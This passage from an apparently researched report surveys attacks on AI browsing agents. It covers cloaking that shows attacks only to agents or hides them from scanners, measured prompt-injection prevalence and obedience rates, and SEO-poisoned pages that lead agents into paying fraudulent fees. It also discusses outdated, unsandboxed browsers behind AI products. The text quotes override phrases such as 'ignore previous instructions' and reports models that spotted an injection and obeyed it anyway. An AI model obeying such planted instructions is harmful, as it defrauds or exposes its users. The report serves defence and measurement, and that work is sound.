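Several of the packages came with lists of IP addresses to avoid. One list held 54,166 addresses, mostly those of search engines, and its seller charged $350 a year for twice-daily updates. Another covered more than 50 million addresses belonging to security companies, universities and cloud providers such as Amazon. The packages also checked each visitor's user-agent string, which identifies the browser, and the referrer. Two of them showed the real page only once a day to each address, so a second visit from the same address that day got the harmless version. Two could require visitors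 to click through a series of pages within minutes, because crawlers often save links to visit later.

To find cloaked pages, the researchers opened each address with 11 different combinations of browser and network. Some imitated Google's crawler, and others imitated a person on a phone or a home connection. Because pages also change for innocent reasons, the researchers repeated every visit three times to see how much each page normally varied. They then used a machine-learning system to classify whether the differences between visitors were suspicious. On pages with known labels, it caught 82% of the cloaked ones and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others.

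They ran the system on 135,577 addresses from Google's search results and advertisements. It flagged 11.7% of search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and popular apps as hiding content from crawlers. After correcting for the system's errors, the rates are about 13% and 5%. The researchers chose these topics because they attract fraud, so the rates don't apply to ordinary searches. Many of the hidden pages also sold dubious goods rather than attacking the browser.

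Nearly half of the cloaked advertisements (49.6%) required the visitor to run JavaScript, which any agent with a real browser does. About 21% checked for Google's crawler by address or name, and 18% waited for a click.

### How cloaking delays blocklists

Browsers warn users about dangerous pages by checking a blocklist, such as Google Safe Browsing. Before adding a page, the list's operator usually sends a crawler to look at it. If a malicious page shows the crawler harmless content, it may stay off the list.

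Oest, Safaei and colleagues tested this in *PhishFarm* (2019) by building phishing sites of their own, which are sites that imitate a real company to steal passwords. The 2,380 harmless copies imitated PayPal, with its permission, and sat on new domains. Some were open to everyone. Others admitted only certain visitors, such as phone users, people in one country or browsers that ran JavaScript. The researchers reported the sites to anti-phishing organisations and waited for browsers to block them. Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, gives the results for the 1,980 sites in the main experiment:

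| | Without cloaking | With cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers reached the phishing page | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| At least one browser blocked the site | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time until blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Even without cloaking, only about half of the sites ended up on a blocklist. No browser ever blocked the sites that admitted only phones. Oest and colleagues reported their findings to the blocklist operators, who then got better at detecting several of the cloaking techniques.

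Those sites did most of their filtering on the server. Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, studied cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser. They collected 112,005 phishing sites in 2018 and 2019, forced each page's JavaScript down every possible path regardless of the code's conditions, and compared screenshots to see whether any path revealed a hidden page. They found this kind of cloaking on 31.3% of the sites, and the share grew from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. Most of the cloaked sites waited for the visitor to do something, such as move the mouse or click a button. All of the sites came from lists of reported phishing, so the count excludes any that hid well enough to avoid being reported.

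Zhang and colleagues then built 150 test sites and reported them to the main anti-phishing organisations. Fifty showed their phishing content after the visitor moved the mouse, 50 after a click on a fake CAPTCHA, and 50 after the visitor answered a request to show notifications. After seven days, Chrome and Opera had blocked none of them. Microsoft Edge had blocked 21 of the CAPTCHA sites, but only because it wrongly classified their scrambled code as malware.

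Two of the same barriers hardly hindered people. All 879 paid volunteers saw the content behind the mouse test and 97.7% got past the fake CAPTCHA, though only 42.6% saw what was behind the notification request. Wang and colleagues had expected attackers to lose victims by using human tests, but by 2019 attackers lost almost none with a well-chosen test.

Attackers can copy what works because many of them use phishing kits, which are ready-made sites that include evasion code. In the CrawlPhish data, a fifth of the versions of cloaking code accounted for about three-quarters of the cloaked sites. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) also attributes the present scale of phishing to kits. One industry group counted more than a million phishing pages in 2024.

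### Agents can look like bots

A honeyclient is a bot that tries to look like a victim. Attackers use cloaking to hide malicious pages from such crawlers. Some of this cloaking would also hide the pages from agents, which are real victims but may look like bots, depending on which browser they use. The table gives the likely results, inferred from how the techniques work because none of the experiments above included an agent.

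| What the page checks | Agent in the user's own browser | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Attacked, because it shares the user's address | Often spared, if it uses a cloud provider's address |
| Browser fingerprint | Usually attacked, unless the page detects the agent's extension | Spared if the browser shows signs of automation |
| Virtual machine | Attacked on an ordinary computer | Spared if it runs in a virtual machine |
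| Human behaviour | Attacked if it clicks or moves the mouse | The same |
| Delay | Attacked if it stays on the page long enough | The same |
| Random choice of visits | Attacked as often as a person | The same |

Hosted agents get the most accidental protection from cloaking, because one of the lists that Invernizzi and colleagues found covered whole cloud providers. An attacker using such a list would show a hosted agent the harmless page meant for crawlers. An agent in the user's own Chrome would not get this protection, and it also has the most logins to lose.

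Tests that check for a human visitor do little to protect either kind. They stop honeyclients that never click, but agents click to carry out their tasks. An agent that closes a dialog box or passes a fake CAPTCHA to continue its task opens the hidden page, as most of the volunteers did. Many agents also take several seconds to choose each action, so they may well outlast a short delay.

This accidental protection won't last if agents become worth attacking, because attackers can easily edit their address lists to remove the ones hosted agents use.

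### Pages meant only for agents

An attacker can also cloak in the opposite direction, showing the attack only to agents and a normal page to people and security scanners. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes this attack and explains why agents are easy to identify. Copies of the same agent look much alike, whereas people's browsers, computers and settings vary widely. Many agents also run on a few common automation libraries that leave recognisable traces. A page can check for the browser extension that some agents use, or detect that a visitor has filled in a whole form at once.

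The language model may be identifiable too. *A Whole New World* cites a technique called LLMmap, which identifies a model and its version from its answers to particular questions. An attacker who knew the model could choose an injection that had already worked on it. This is harder than checking the browser, because the page would first have to get the agent to answer.

Attackers often need no detection technique of their own, because companies such as OpenAI publish how to recognise their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) explains that the fetchers AI companies use to read pages are identified by name and come from published addresses, so that each site can decide whether to admit them and what to show them. A malicious site can use the same information to decide which visitors to attack.

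The paper calls this agent-targeted cloaking and presents PARALLAX, a tool for measuring it. PARALLAX separates the changes a site makes because a visitor has declared itself an agent from the normal variation between visits. It sorts these changes by type, from a flat refusal to text that only models see, and tests how each type affects agents' answers. The types matter because a site may have good reasons to refuse an agent. A refusal might leave the user without an answer, whereas a hidden instruction could give them a false one or make the agent act for someone else.

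*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* notes that when a site cloaked against a search engine, people who clicked through saw the page hidden from the crawler and could complain. An agent's user may never open the page. Even if they do, perhaps because the agent's answer looks odd, they will get the harmless version.

Criminals already have most of the tools for this attack. The packages that Invernizzi and colleagues bought recognise visitors by name or address and send them to a separate page, so an attacker would only have to swap the two pages. Neither this ease nor the fact that a site treats agents differently is evidence that anyone is using the attack.

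Agents could stop identifying themselves and try to pass for people. This would make it harder for attackers to serve malicious pages only to agents, but it would also expose agents to all the attacks that cloaked pages show only to people, and honest sites could no longer choose which agents to admit.

### What a clean scan is worth

Some designs scan a page before the agent opens it. Suppose a malicious page shows its attack to the scanner on 30% of visits and to the agent on 90%, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that 10 out of 10,000 pages are malicious, matching the rate of about one in a thousand that the early crawls found.

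On average, the scanner catches 3 of the 10 malicious pages and clears the remaining 9,997 pages, 7 of which are malicious. If the agent opens every cleared page, it meets an average of 6.3 attacks (7 × 0.9), compared with 9 without the scanner. The scan therefore removes 30% of the risk.

More generally, if *p* is the chance that a page is malicious before the scan, the chance after a clean result is 0.7*p* / (1 − 0.3*p*). A clean scan lowers a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 0.7 in 1,000. If the agent had reason to put the chance at 50%, a clean scan would lower it only to 41%.

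Scanning a page again from a different address and browser would help more than scanning it several times from the same ones. If every scan had an independent 30% chance of success, 13 scans would catch 99% of the malicious pages, but repeated scans from the same scanner are probably not independent. A page that chose its victims at random would attack the scanner as often as the agent. The gap between the scanner's 30% and the agent's 90% suggests that the page usually recognises the scanner, in which case it will probably recognise it on the next 12 scans too.

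A survey that used this scanner would also undercount attacks, finding 3 in 10,000 pages where an agent opening the same pages would encounter 9.

If a page attacks only agents, an ordinary scanner never sees the attack, so a clean result doesn't show that the page is safe for an agent. To detect the attack, the scanner has to look like the agent, ideally by using the same browser and network. It could then compare the page it receives with the one a person would receive, allowing for ordinary variation as Invernizzi and colleagues did. Most work on cloaking aimed to make scanners look more like people, which doesn't help with these pages.

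Checking the copy that the agent itself receives would be better still. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that a search engine attach to each link a short summary of the page its crawler saw. The user's browser would compare the summary with the page it received and warn the user if they were very different. News sites and other pages that change often would cause false alarms, but an attacker who showed the crawler and the visitor completely different pages would risk triggering a warning.

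Chrome checks for phishing in the visitor's own browser. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, which examined Chrome's source code from 2019 to 2023, reports that the results also feed the Safe Browsing blocklist, which Firefox, Safari and Opera use as well. An agent's harness could run a similar check on the text or screenshot before sending it to the model, which would cover pages that only agents see. The harness would have to repeat the check whenever the page changed, since a page can look harmless at first and show its instructions later. The check would also come too late to stop an exploit.

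## How common are malicious pages today, and how often do they succeed in steering an agent?

Roughly one page in 120,000 on the public web contains an injection, which is text meant to take over an AI system that reads it. Most injections are jokes, protests against scraping or attempts at promotion. Only about one in a hundred is meant to cause something as serious as deleting a database or revealing a secret. Models rarely obey the injections that researchers have collected from real sites, but most of those are crude and few target a particular agent. An attacker who first tests an injection on the agent they want to hijack should succeed much more often.

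### The decline of the mass drive-by

Most of the drive-by attacks in the early crawls needed software that few people still run, such as Internet Explorer or the Java plugin. Chrome dropped the Java plugin in 2015, Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. The major browsers now also update themselves, so an attacker can no longer count on most visitors' browsers still having last year's flaws.

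This took away most of the market for exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made exploits that criminals try on every visitor to a page. Against an up-to-date browser, an attacker needs a zero-day and usually a second flaw to escape the browser sandbox. Those are expensive, and each use risks revealing the flaw to the browser's developers, who then fix it. Attackers therefore have more reason to save such an exploit for chosen victims than to use it on every visitor to an ordinary site. They might hack a site that those victims visit and attack only them. An agent with a current browser is unlikely to meet a working exploit on a random page, though an agent that works for a journalist or a bank employee may be among the chosen victims.

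A flaw in the software behind websites could still put attacks on many legitimate sites at once. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. Five days is too short to rule out a later rise in hacked sites. Anyone who controls a server can also add a prompt injection to its pages, and a plain-text injection works just as well when the browser is fully patched.

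### Counting injections

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern equivalent of the early crawls. An injection is indirect when it reaches the model through something the model reads, such as a web page, rather than through the user's message. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). These pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

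The search used 3,963 phrases, which were either taken from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", or made from those by swapping in synonyms. It found 27,860 matches in the archive. Many of these were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups of similar cases and checked the doubtful ones individually. Text that addresses an AI can be harmless even when it gives orders. For example, an article on prompt injection by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

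After this check, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The early crawls found drive-by downloads on ordinary pages more than a hundred times as often.

As with drive-by downloads, a few sources account for most of the pages. Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these. The most common template is a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Several other templates appeared on hundreds of pages but only one host, so the number of hosts is again a better guide than the number of pages.

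Injections written by visitors also look more common when counted by host. In the Common Crawl data, site operators were responsible for 81% of injections. Comments and other posts by visitors made up under 2%, but they appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. They matter more to an agent than their small share of injections would imply, because the site's owner may be honest and unaware of them.

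Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even among highly ranked domains. This is a problem for agents because people are likely to send them to those sites.

Many injections had been online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. Attackers who spread malware in 2010 often abandoned a domain within days or hours to avoid blocklists. The people who write these injections evidently don't feel that pressure, perhaps because most of their injections aren't worth blocking.

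### Which injections an agent would read

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Headers don't appear in the DOM or a screenshot, so a browsing agent that works from either would normally not receive these injections. A simpler tool that fetches pages might pass them to its model.

Another 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues opened those pages in January 2026, only 236 of the injections (5%) were visible on the screen. Another 59% were present but hidden, often because the text matched the background color or another element covered it. Most of the rest had disappeared. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss nearly all the injections in this collection, while one that reads the page's text might receive many of the hidden ones.

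This advantage may not last, because an attacker who wants to reach a screenshot agent can put the text in plain view, though people are then more likely to notice it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports that visible text was the most common delivery method in the team's detections, at 37.8%. One example was a line in the footer of a fake betting site, where few people would look.

### What the injections ask for

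Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they collected by aim. An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output, for instance with random numbers | 8,469 | 6,987 |
| Stop an AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal that it is one | 3,096 | 2,356 |
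| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Change the model's own behavior or remove its limits | 295 | 220 |
| Run a command, such as one that deletes a database | 157 | 141 |
| Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions to the model | 13 | 10 |

The last two rows contain at most 170 injections, or 1.1% of the collection. If the mix was the same in the Common Crawl data alone, about one page in ten million had an injection from either row. Some of these are minor, since nine of the 13 in the last row are requests only for the developer's instructions. The other four are requests for secrets.

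Annoyed site owners wrote most of these instructions. Someone whose page tells an AI to output random numbers probably wants to ruin the data of a company that is scraping the site. A user's agent that visits the page to compare prices may also follow the instruction and fail at its task, but this does not put the user's accounts at risk.

Google found a similar mixture when it scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Some injections were pranks, such as "Tweet like a bird" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Others asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. One sent AI readers to a page that streams text forever.

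Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. It considered most of these unsophisticated, and at least one looked like a website owner's experiment. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be a few pages or several thousand.

A newer study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), examined only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, usually to point them to a file or tool made for agents. Thirty sites sent injections, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps, the security company that published the study, later checked llms.txt files, in which sites leave guidance for AI systems. Of 113,457 sites with an llms.txt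 response, two had injection attempts.

Unit 42's figures look more alarming. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the attacker aims it recorded, and attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5%, though irrelevant output was the most common aim at 28.6%. Unit 42 does not say how many pages it scanned, so its percentages show the mix of injections but not how common they are. It also grades each injection by the damage it would do if a model obeyed, so a hidden "delete your database" comment counts as critical. Google considered similar commands unlikely to work and close to pranks. Both assessments can be right, because a prank can do damage if the agent obeys it and has access to a database.

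A few of Unit 42's cases were clearly serious. In December 2025 it found a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The page's creator hid the text in several ways, encoded it, repeated it in several languages and labelled the different methods in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer. Another site loaded a script with instructions for AI agents to sign their users up for a paid "pro" plan and start a Google login. That injection would only work on an agent much like the ones people now connect to their accounts. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified injections from live sites, including attempts at financial fraud and theft of API keys (passwords that programs use).

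### What the scans leave out

These counts are minimums, and the largest gap is probably social media. Google notes that Common Crawl skips sites with login walls, including most major social networks, which Google plans to study separately. Strangers can post text on these networks, and agents are likely to be logged in to them. The Reddit injections that Iqbal cites are an example.

An archive also misses injections that sites show only to agents, a limit Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Some sites therefore already do the sorting that cloaking requires, though this doesn't mean that they cloak. None of the injection scans had a second source of evidence, like Google's records of cloaking servers, for estimating how much they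 missed.

The search method also limits the results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections directly ordered the model to abandon its task, but they had searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly injections of that kind. They probably missed injections that pose as help with the user's task, and their count excludes fake shops.

Common Crawl consists mostly of static pages, so it probably contains little of what scripts add after a page loads. Scripts add much of the advertising, which was an important route for attacks in the early crawls.

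### Traps that wait in search results

An attacker doesn't need many malicious pages if the right one appears when an agent searches. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns that filled their pages with keywords to rank highly in search results, a practice known as SEO poisoning.

The first campaign targeted agents that write software. Its page posed as documentation for a Python package called requests-secure-v2, which a programmer's agent might find while looking up an error message. Hidden text told the agent that the error meant it needed a $3 license key, and gave a link for paying by card. The page repeated this claim in its structured data, machine-readable information that search engines use to interpret a page, where an agent might trust it more. The page could also start a payment of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency,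 then display a fake key. The attacker had ten projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to similar sites.

The visible page offered people the same payment options, so the attack combined injection with ordinary fraud. A human developer might hesitate to pay for an unfamiliar package, but an agent with a payment tool might treat the fee as one more step in fixing the error.

Zscaler found that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media, none matched the amount the site requested, so they are not evidence that any agent paid. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate. A charge of a few dollars is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert and may fall within the spending limit a user set for an agent.

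The second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency investments, at the address debank.auction. Hidden text instructed the model to treat the copy as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login". An AI search tool that followed these instructions would link its user to the fake site, where the user might then type in a password with no agent involved.

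Zscaler gave the page to 26 models and asked which addresses were trustworthy. Every model recognised the fake when the official site was among the pages. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was shown with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. An agent that opens its user's bank from a saved bookmark should therefore be safer than one that searches for the bank each time, because it has the correct address before it sees any fake page.

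### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections they had collected work. They chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each affected page, for a total of 5,200 runs. They checked every answer by hand and found that the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

How often models obeyed depended heavily on which version of the page they received. They obeyed 3.9% of the time when given plain text with all formatting removed, 1.1% when given the HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% when given the full server response, including headers. The formatting probably helped by revealing that text was hidden or outside the main content. A harness that strips a page down to save space may remove clues that would help a model recognize malicious text.

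However, the lower rates partly reflect runs that failed before the model could answer, rather than resistance to the attack. The full server response was so long that 25.8% of the runs using it ended in an error, compared with 0.7% for plain text.

Small models were the most vulnerable, obeying injections 8% of the time on plain text. Closed-source models, the kind most commercial agents use, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of runs. But in six runs across all the models, the model identified the injection and then followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

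These results are hard to apply to an agent with real accounts. The models had no tools and could only write a summary, so an injection could do no more than spoil the summary. Most of the injections also asked for something silly. A model that would add a joke to a summary might refuse to send money, so the success rate for harmful requests could be lower. However, none of the injections were written for these models or this task, and a tailored injection could succeed more often.

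Zscaler's test of the first campaign came closer to real use, because the agent could browse and make payments, though it ran in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. The agent paid with 4 of the 26 models (15%): Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are behind the current state of the art, but companies often keep using older or cheaper models to save money. The 15% is a share of models, not of attempts, so it doesn't show how often an agent using any one model would pay.

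The user's wording can matter as much as the model. In October 2026, Andrews tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with instructions planted in headers. The agent could read these instructions even during a routine job, such as checking whether a site was online. The models did not act on them by default, but when the user had told the agent to follow the site's directions, it obeyed in 7 of 9 runs.

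Nine runs is a small test, but people often make such requests. Someone who wants a parking permit may well tell the agent to follow whatever instructions are on the city's website. That request would be sensible if made to a person, who would know that it covers the application form and not a strange command in the page's code.

### Attacks made for the agent

Injections written by researchers succeed more often than those pranksters have already put on the web. In 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against injections designed to hijack it. According to Andrews, 23.6% of the attacks worked without the extension's safeguards and 11.2% worked with them.

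Those rates are out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the models several times. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reports. The same summary warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. A better average can hide a new weakness that an attacker could exploit.

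Injections have also worked against finished products this year. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another website, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials. Such demonstrations show that an attack on a given product is possible, but not how often it would work, because a researcher can keep trying and publish the version that succeeds.

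A criminal can make repeated attempts too, so a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

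Real attempts are not independent. A text that fails once may fail every time it is shown to the same model, in which case the formula overestimates the risk. But an attacker who changes the text after each failure can learn which approaches come closest to working, and may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

The attacker doesn't have to involve the victim in these attempts, either. If the agent is a public product, the attacker can open an account, set up a test page and try hundreds of injections in private, then expose the victim's agent only to the one that worked. For this attacker, the success rate a developer measures on a fixed list of injections mainly indicates how long the preparation will take. A developer can make the preparation harder by watching for accounts that run such tests and by updating the model often, since a new version may resist an injection that worked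 on the old one.

Some attackers don't care which agents they hijack. If 100,000 agents read a page and its injection works on 0.1% of them, it hijacks about 100. Each user's risk from that page is small, but the attacker may still make a profit. But if someone's accounts are worth a lot, an attacker may be willing to spend weeks finding an injection for that person's agent alone.

### The measured rates together

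| What the researchers measured | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues: pages with an injection, October 2025 | 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages | 1 in 124,000 |
| Khodayari and colleagues: hosts with an injection | 285 of 24.8 million hosts | 1 in 87,000 |
| Khodayari and colleagues: injections that ask for commands, secrets or developer instructions | at most 170 of 15,387 injections | 1.1% |
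| Andrews: injections among sites that address AI in headers, September 2026 | 30 of 7,959 sites | 0.4% |
| Khodayari and colleagues: model obeyed while summarising | 81 of 5,200 runs | 1.6% |
| The same, closed-source models only | 5 of 800 runs | 0.6% |
| The same, small models reading plain text | 24 of 300 runs | 8% |
| Zscaler: agent made the fraudulent payment | 4 of 26 models | 15% |
| Zscaler: model accepted the fake DeBank site in at least one setting | 2 of 26 models | 8% |
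| Andrews: agent obeyed after the user told it to follow the site | 7 of 9 runs | 78% |
| Darinor: injection could read data across sites | 4 of 7 agentic browsers | 57% |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025, without safeguards | share of test attacks | 23.6% |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025, with safeguards | share of test attacks | 11.2% |

None of the 2026 rows gives a success rate for a current agentic browser, with its safeguards on, against an attacker who rewrites the injection after each failure. That is the most important rate for anyone whose accounts are worth targeting, and it would be hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. The scans also count pages rather than visits, and none of these figures measures how many injections an agent would encounter in a month. An agent that spends its day on job boards and shopping sites will encounter more than one that mostly opens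 the same few large sites.

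## Are the browsers that agents use patched and sandboxed?

An agent that works in the user's own Chrome usually has a patched and sandboxed browser, because Chrome updates itself. Server-side browsers are often less secure. In March 2021, researchers found automated browsers behind 254 popular websites, and 168 of those sites used versions with publicly documented exploits. More recently, security researchers took control of servers behind several AI products through browser flaws that already had patches. Slow updates are now riskier because an AI model can turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours.

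### Why unattended browsers fall behind

A server-side browser is usually part of a larger program, which controls it through an automation tool such as Puppeteer or Playwright. *Server-Side Browsers* (Musch, Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) reports that each release of Puppeteer comes with one version of Chromium, which Puppeteer's developers call "the only version it is guaranteed to work with". If Chromium updated itself, a command the program relies on might stop working, and nobody would be at the screen to notice. The operator therefore has to update the tool and the browser together and test the program again. Installing security patches on the server doesn't update the browser, because the browser came with the tool.

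Some operators use tools that no longer receive updates. The creator of PhantomJS, an early automated browser, announced the end of its development in early 2018. Developers downloaded it nearly 14 million more times before Musch and colleagues wrote their paper.

Operators also delay updates because they trust the version they have already tested. *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (Li and Wang) describes teams at AI companies that keep an old browser image (a stored copy of the browser and its setup) because a new version might display pages differently. This worry is reasonable for an agent, since a small change in how a page loads could break a task that worked before.

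The sandbox is often missing because it can conflict with the containers in which companies tend to run server software. A container packages a program with everything it needs and partly walls it off from the rest of the machine. On Linux, Chrome builds its sandbox from operating system features that some container platforms block to make it harder for an attacker to break out of the container. Without those features, Chrome fails to start. The quickest fix is a start-up option that turns the sandbox off, and Li and Wang found that many teams use it.

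Li and Wang advise operators to fix the container's permissions instead. But one of their suggested fixes gives the container a very broad administrative permission, which weakens its isolation. A narrower rule that allows only what the sandbox needs is safer but takes more work to write.

Turning off the sandbox makes an attack much easier, because the attacker no longer needs a second flaw to escape the renderer process. With just the first, they can reach everything in the container, which may include passwords for the company's other systems.

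Browsers also fall out of date in consumer products where browsing is a minor feature. For *Shiny Shells, Rusty Cores*, Franken, Claeys and colleagues (2025) had volunteers test the browsers built into 53 products, such as televisions, e-readers and cars. Many used outdated engines, and some engines were already obsolete when the product went on sale.

### Luring servers to a test page

Musch and colleagues reversed the honeyclient's method by setting up a harmless page and luring other people's automated browsers to it. They wanted to know which websites would open an address supplied by a stranger, and with what browser. Sites do this to preview a link, for example, or to check a page for malware.

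From March 3 to 11, 2021, their crawler went through the 100,000 most popular websites and successfully visited about 79,000 of them. It left the address of the test page in three kinds of places:

- the referrer, which some analytics programs follow to see where a visitor came from
- parts of a web address that already held another address, or had a name like "url" or "site"
- forms, of which it filled in about 2.5 million

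Every address was unique, so a visit to the test page showed which site had received that address and how. Within a week of the crawler's visits, 4,850 domains (about 6% of the sites) had opened at least one address. Most used simple programs that download a page without running its code. For 760 domains, the visitor to the test page ran JavaScript, which meant it was a real browser.

Some of those 760 visitors could have been people, such as an administrator who noticed a strange address in a log and clicked it. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as automated only if it arrived within three minutes. They doubled that limit for each sign of automation, such as a browser that reported running on Windows in one place and Linux in another. This left 254 domains, and forms accounted for about two-thirds of them.

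About a quarter of the automated visits sent obviously false information about themselves, so the user-agent string was not a reliable guide to a browser's version. The test page therefore checked for 590 features that browser makers had added over the years. For instance, a browser with WeakRef but not AggregateError had to be Chrome 84, because Chrome added the first in version 84 and the second in version 85. When the features and the browser's self-reported information indicated different versions, Musch and colleagues used the newest, so their count leans towards treating browsers as safe.

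Chrome 86 and older versions counted as vulnerable because working demonstrations of attacks on them were already public. By that standard, 168 of the 254 domains (66%) had a vulnerable browser. The most common version was Chrome 84, which was almost eight months old. Even among the top 10,000 sites, more than half of those with an automated browser were vulnerable.

Musch and colleagues could not legally attack the browsers, so they couldn't check how well they were isolated. Some may have run in an isolated network or a locked-down virtual machine, where a successful exploit would have given the attacker little. The 168 domains therefore had vulnerable browsers but not necessarily vulnerable servers. However, the crawler missed any browser that only logged-in users could trigger, and any that visited pages only after a long wait in a queue.

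The crawl also predates today's browsing agents. The browsers it found mostly belonged to ordinary websites, so the 66% isn't an estimate for agents. But developers build agents with similar automation tools, which still leave updates to the operator.

### Four AI products

Li and Wang work at Xuanwu Lab, a security lab at the Chinese company Tencent. They attacked the browsers behind several AI products to see how far they could get, which Musch and colleagues could not do. They presented the results at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025 and described four cases in the white paper two months later, without naming the products.

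| What the browser did | Version | Browser sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened pages for an AI search product | Chrome 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| Took screenshots for an AI product | An older version, number not given | On | Code ran in the browser, which could also reach an internal cloud service |
| Opened links that users put in a chat | Chrome 121 | Not stated, but probably off | Control of the server |
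| Indexed pages in the background for an AI search product | Chrome 122 | Off | Control of the server |

Google released Chrome 120, 121 and 122 between December 2023 and February 2024. Li and Wang don't say when they ran each test, but the versions were nearly two years old by the time of the conference. In the third case, they list every flaw they used, and none allowed an escape from the browser sandbox, so the sandbox was probably off.

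Each company had tried to keep hostile pages away from its browser. The first product allowed only sites on a trusted list, but one of them was a large search site that forwards visitors to other addresses. The product checked the address it was given but not where the browser ended up. The screenshot feature also had a trusted list, which included the company's own domain. Another feature of the same product let users publish pages on that domain, so the researchers could put their code there.

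The chat product removed scripts from pages before opening them, but its filter detected only one of the ways a page can run code. The last product would not open the researchers' address, but one of its browsers visited it three days later. That browser belonged to an undocumented background system that collected addresses from users' past questions.

These failures matter because a list of permitted sites is a common way to restrict agents. The list has to apply to every address the browser loads, including redirects. Even then, it offers little protection on sites where strangers can post, as the crawls of 2006 and 2007 showed.

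In the screenshot case, the sandbox stopped the researchers' code from reading an ordinary system file, but the browser could still send requests to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a server can obtain its own credentials. A sandbox restricts what a compromised renderer can do to the machine, but a company needs separate network rules to keep the browser away from its internal network.

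Li and Wang say the affected products serve more than a billion people in total, but that doesn't mean an attacker could have reached all of those people's data. The four cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them as examples and don't say how many products resisted. They also have a remedy to promote, an open-source tool called SEChrome that restricts what a compromised browser can do. Still, getting control of even one server behind a popular AI product is serious, and they did it in at least three cases.

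### How far behind are agentic browsers?

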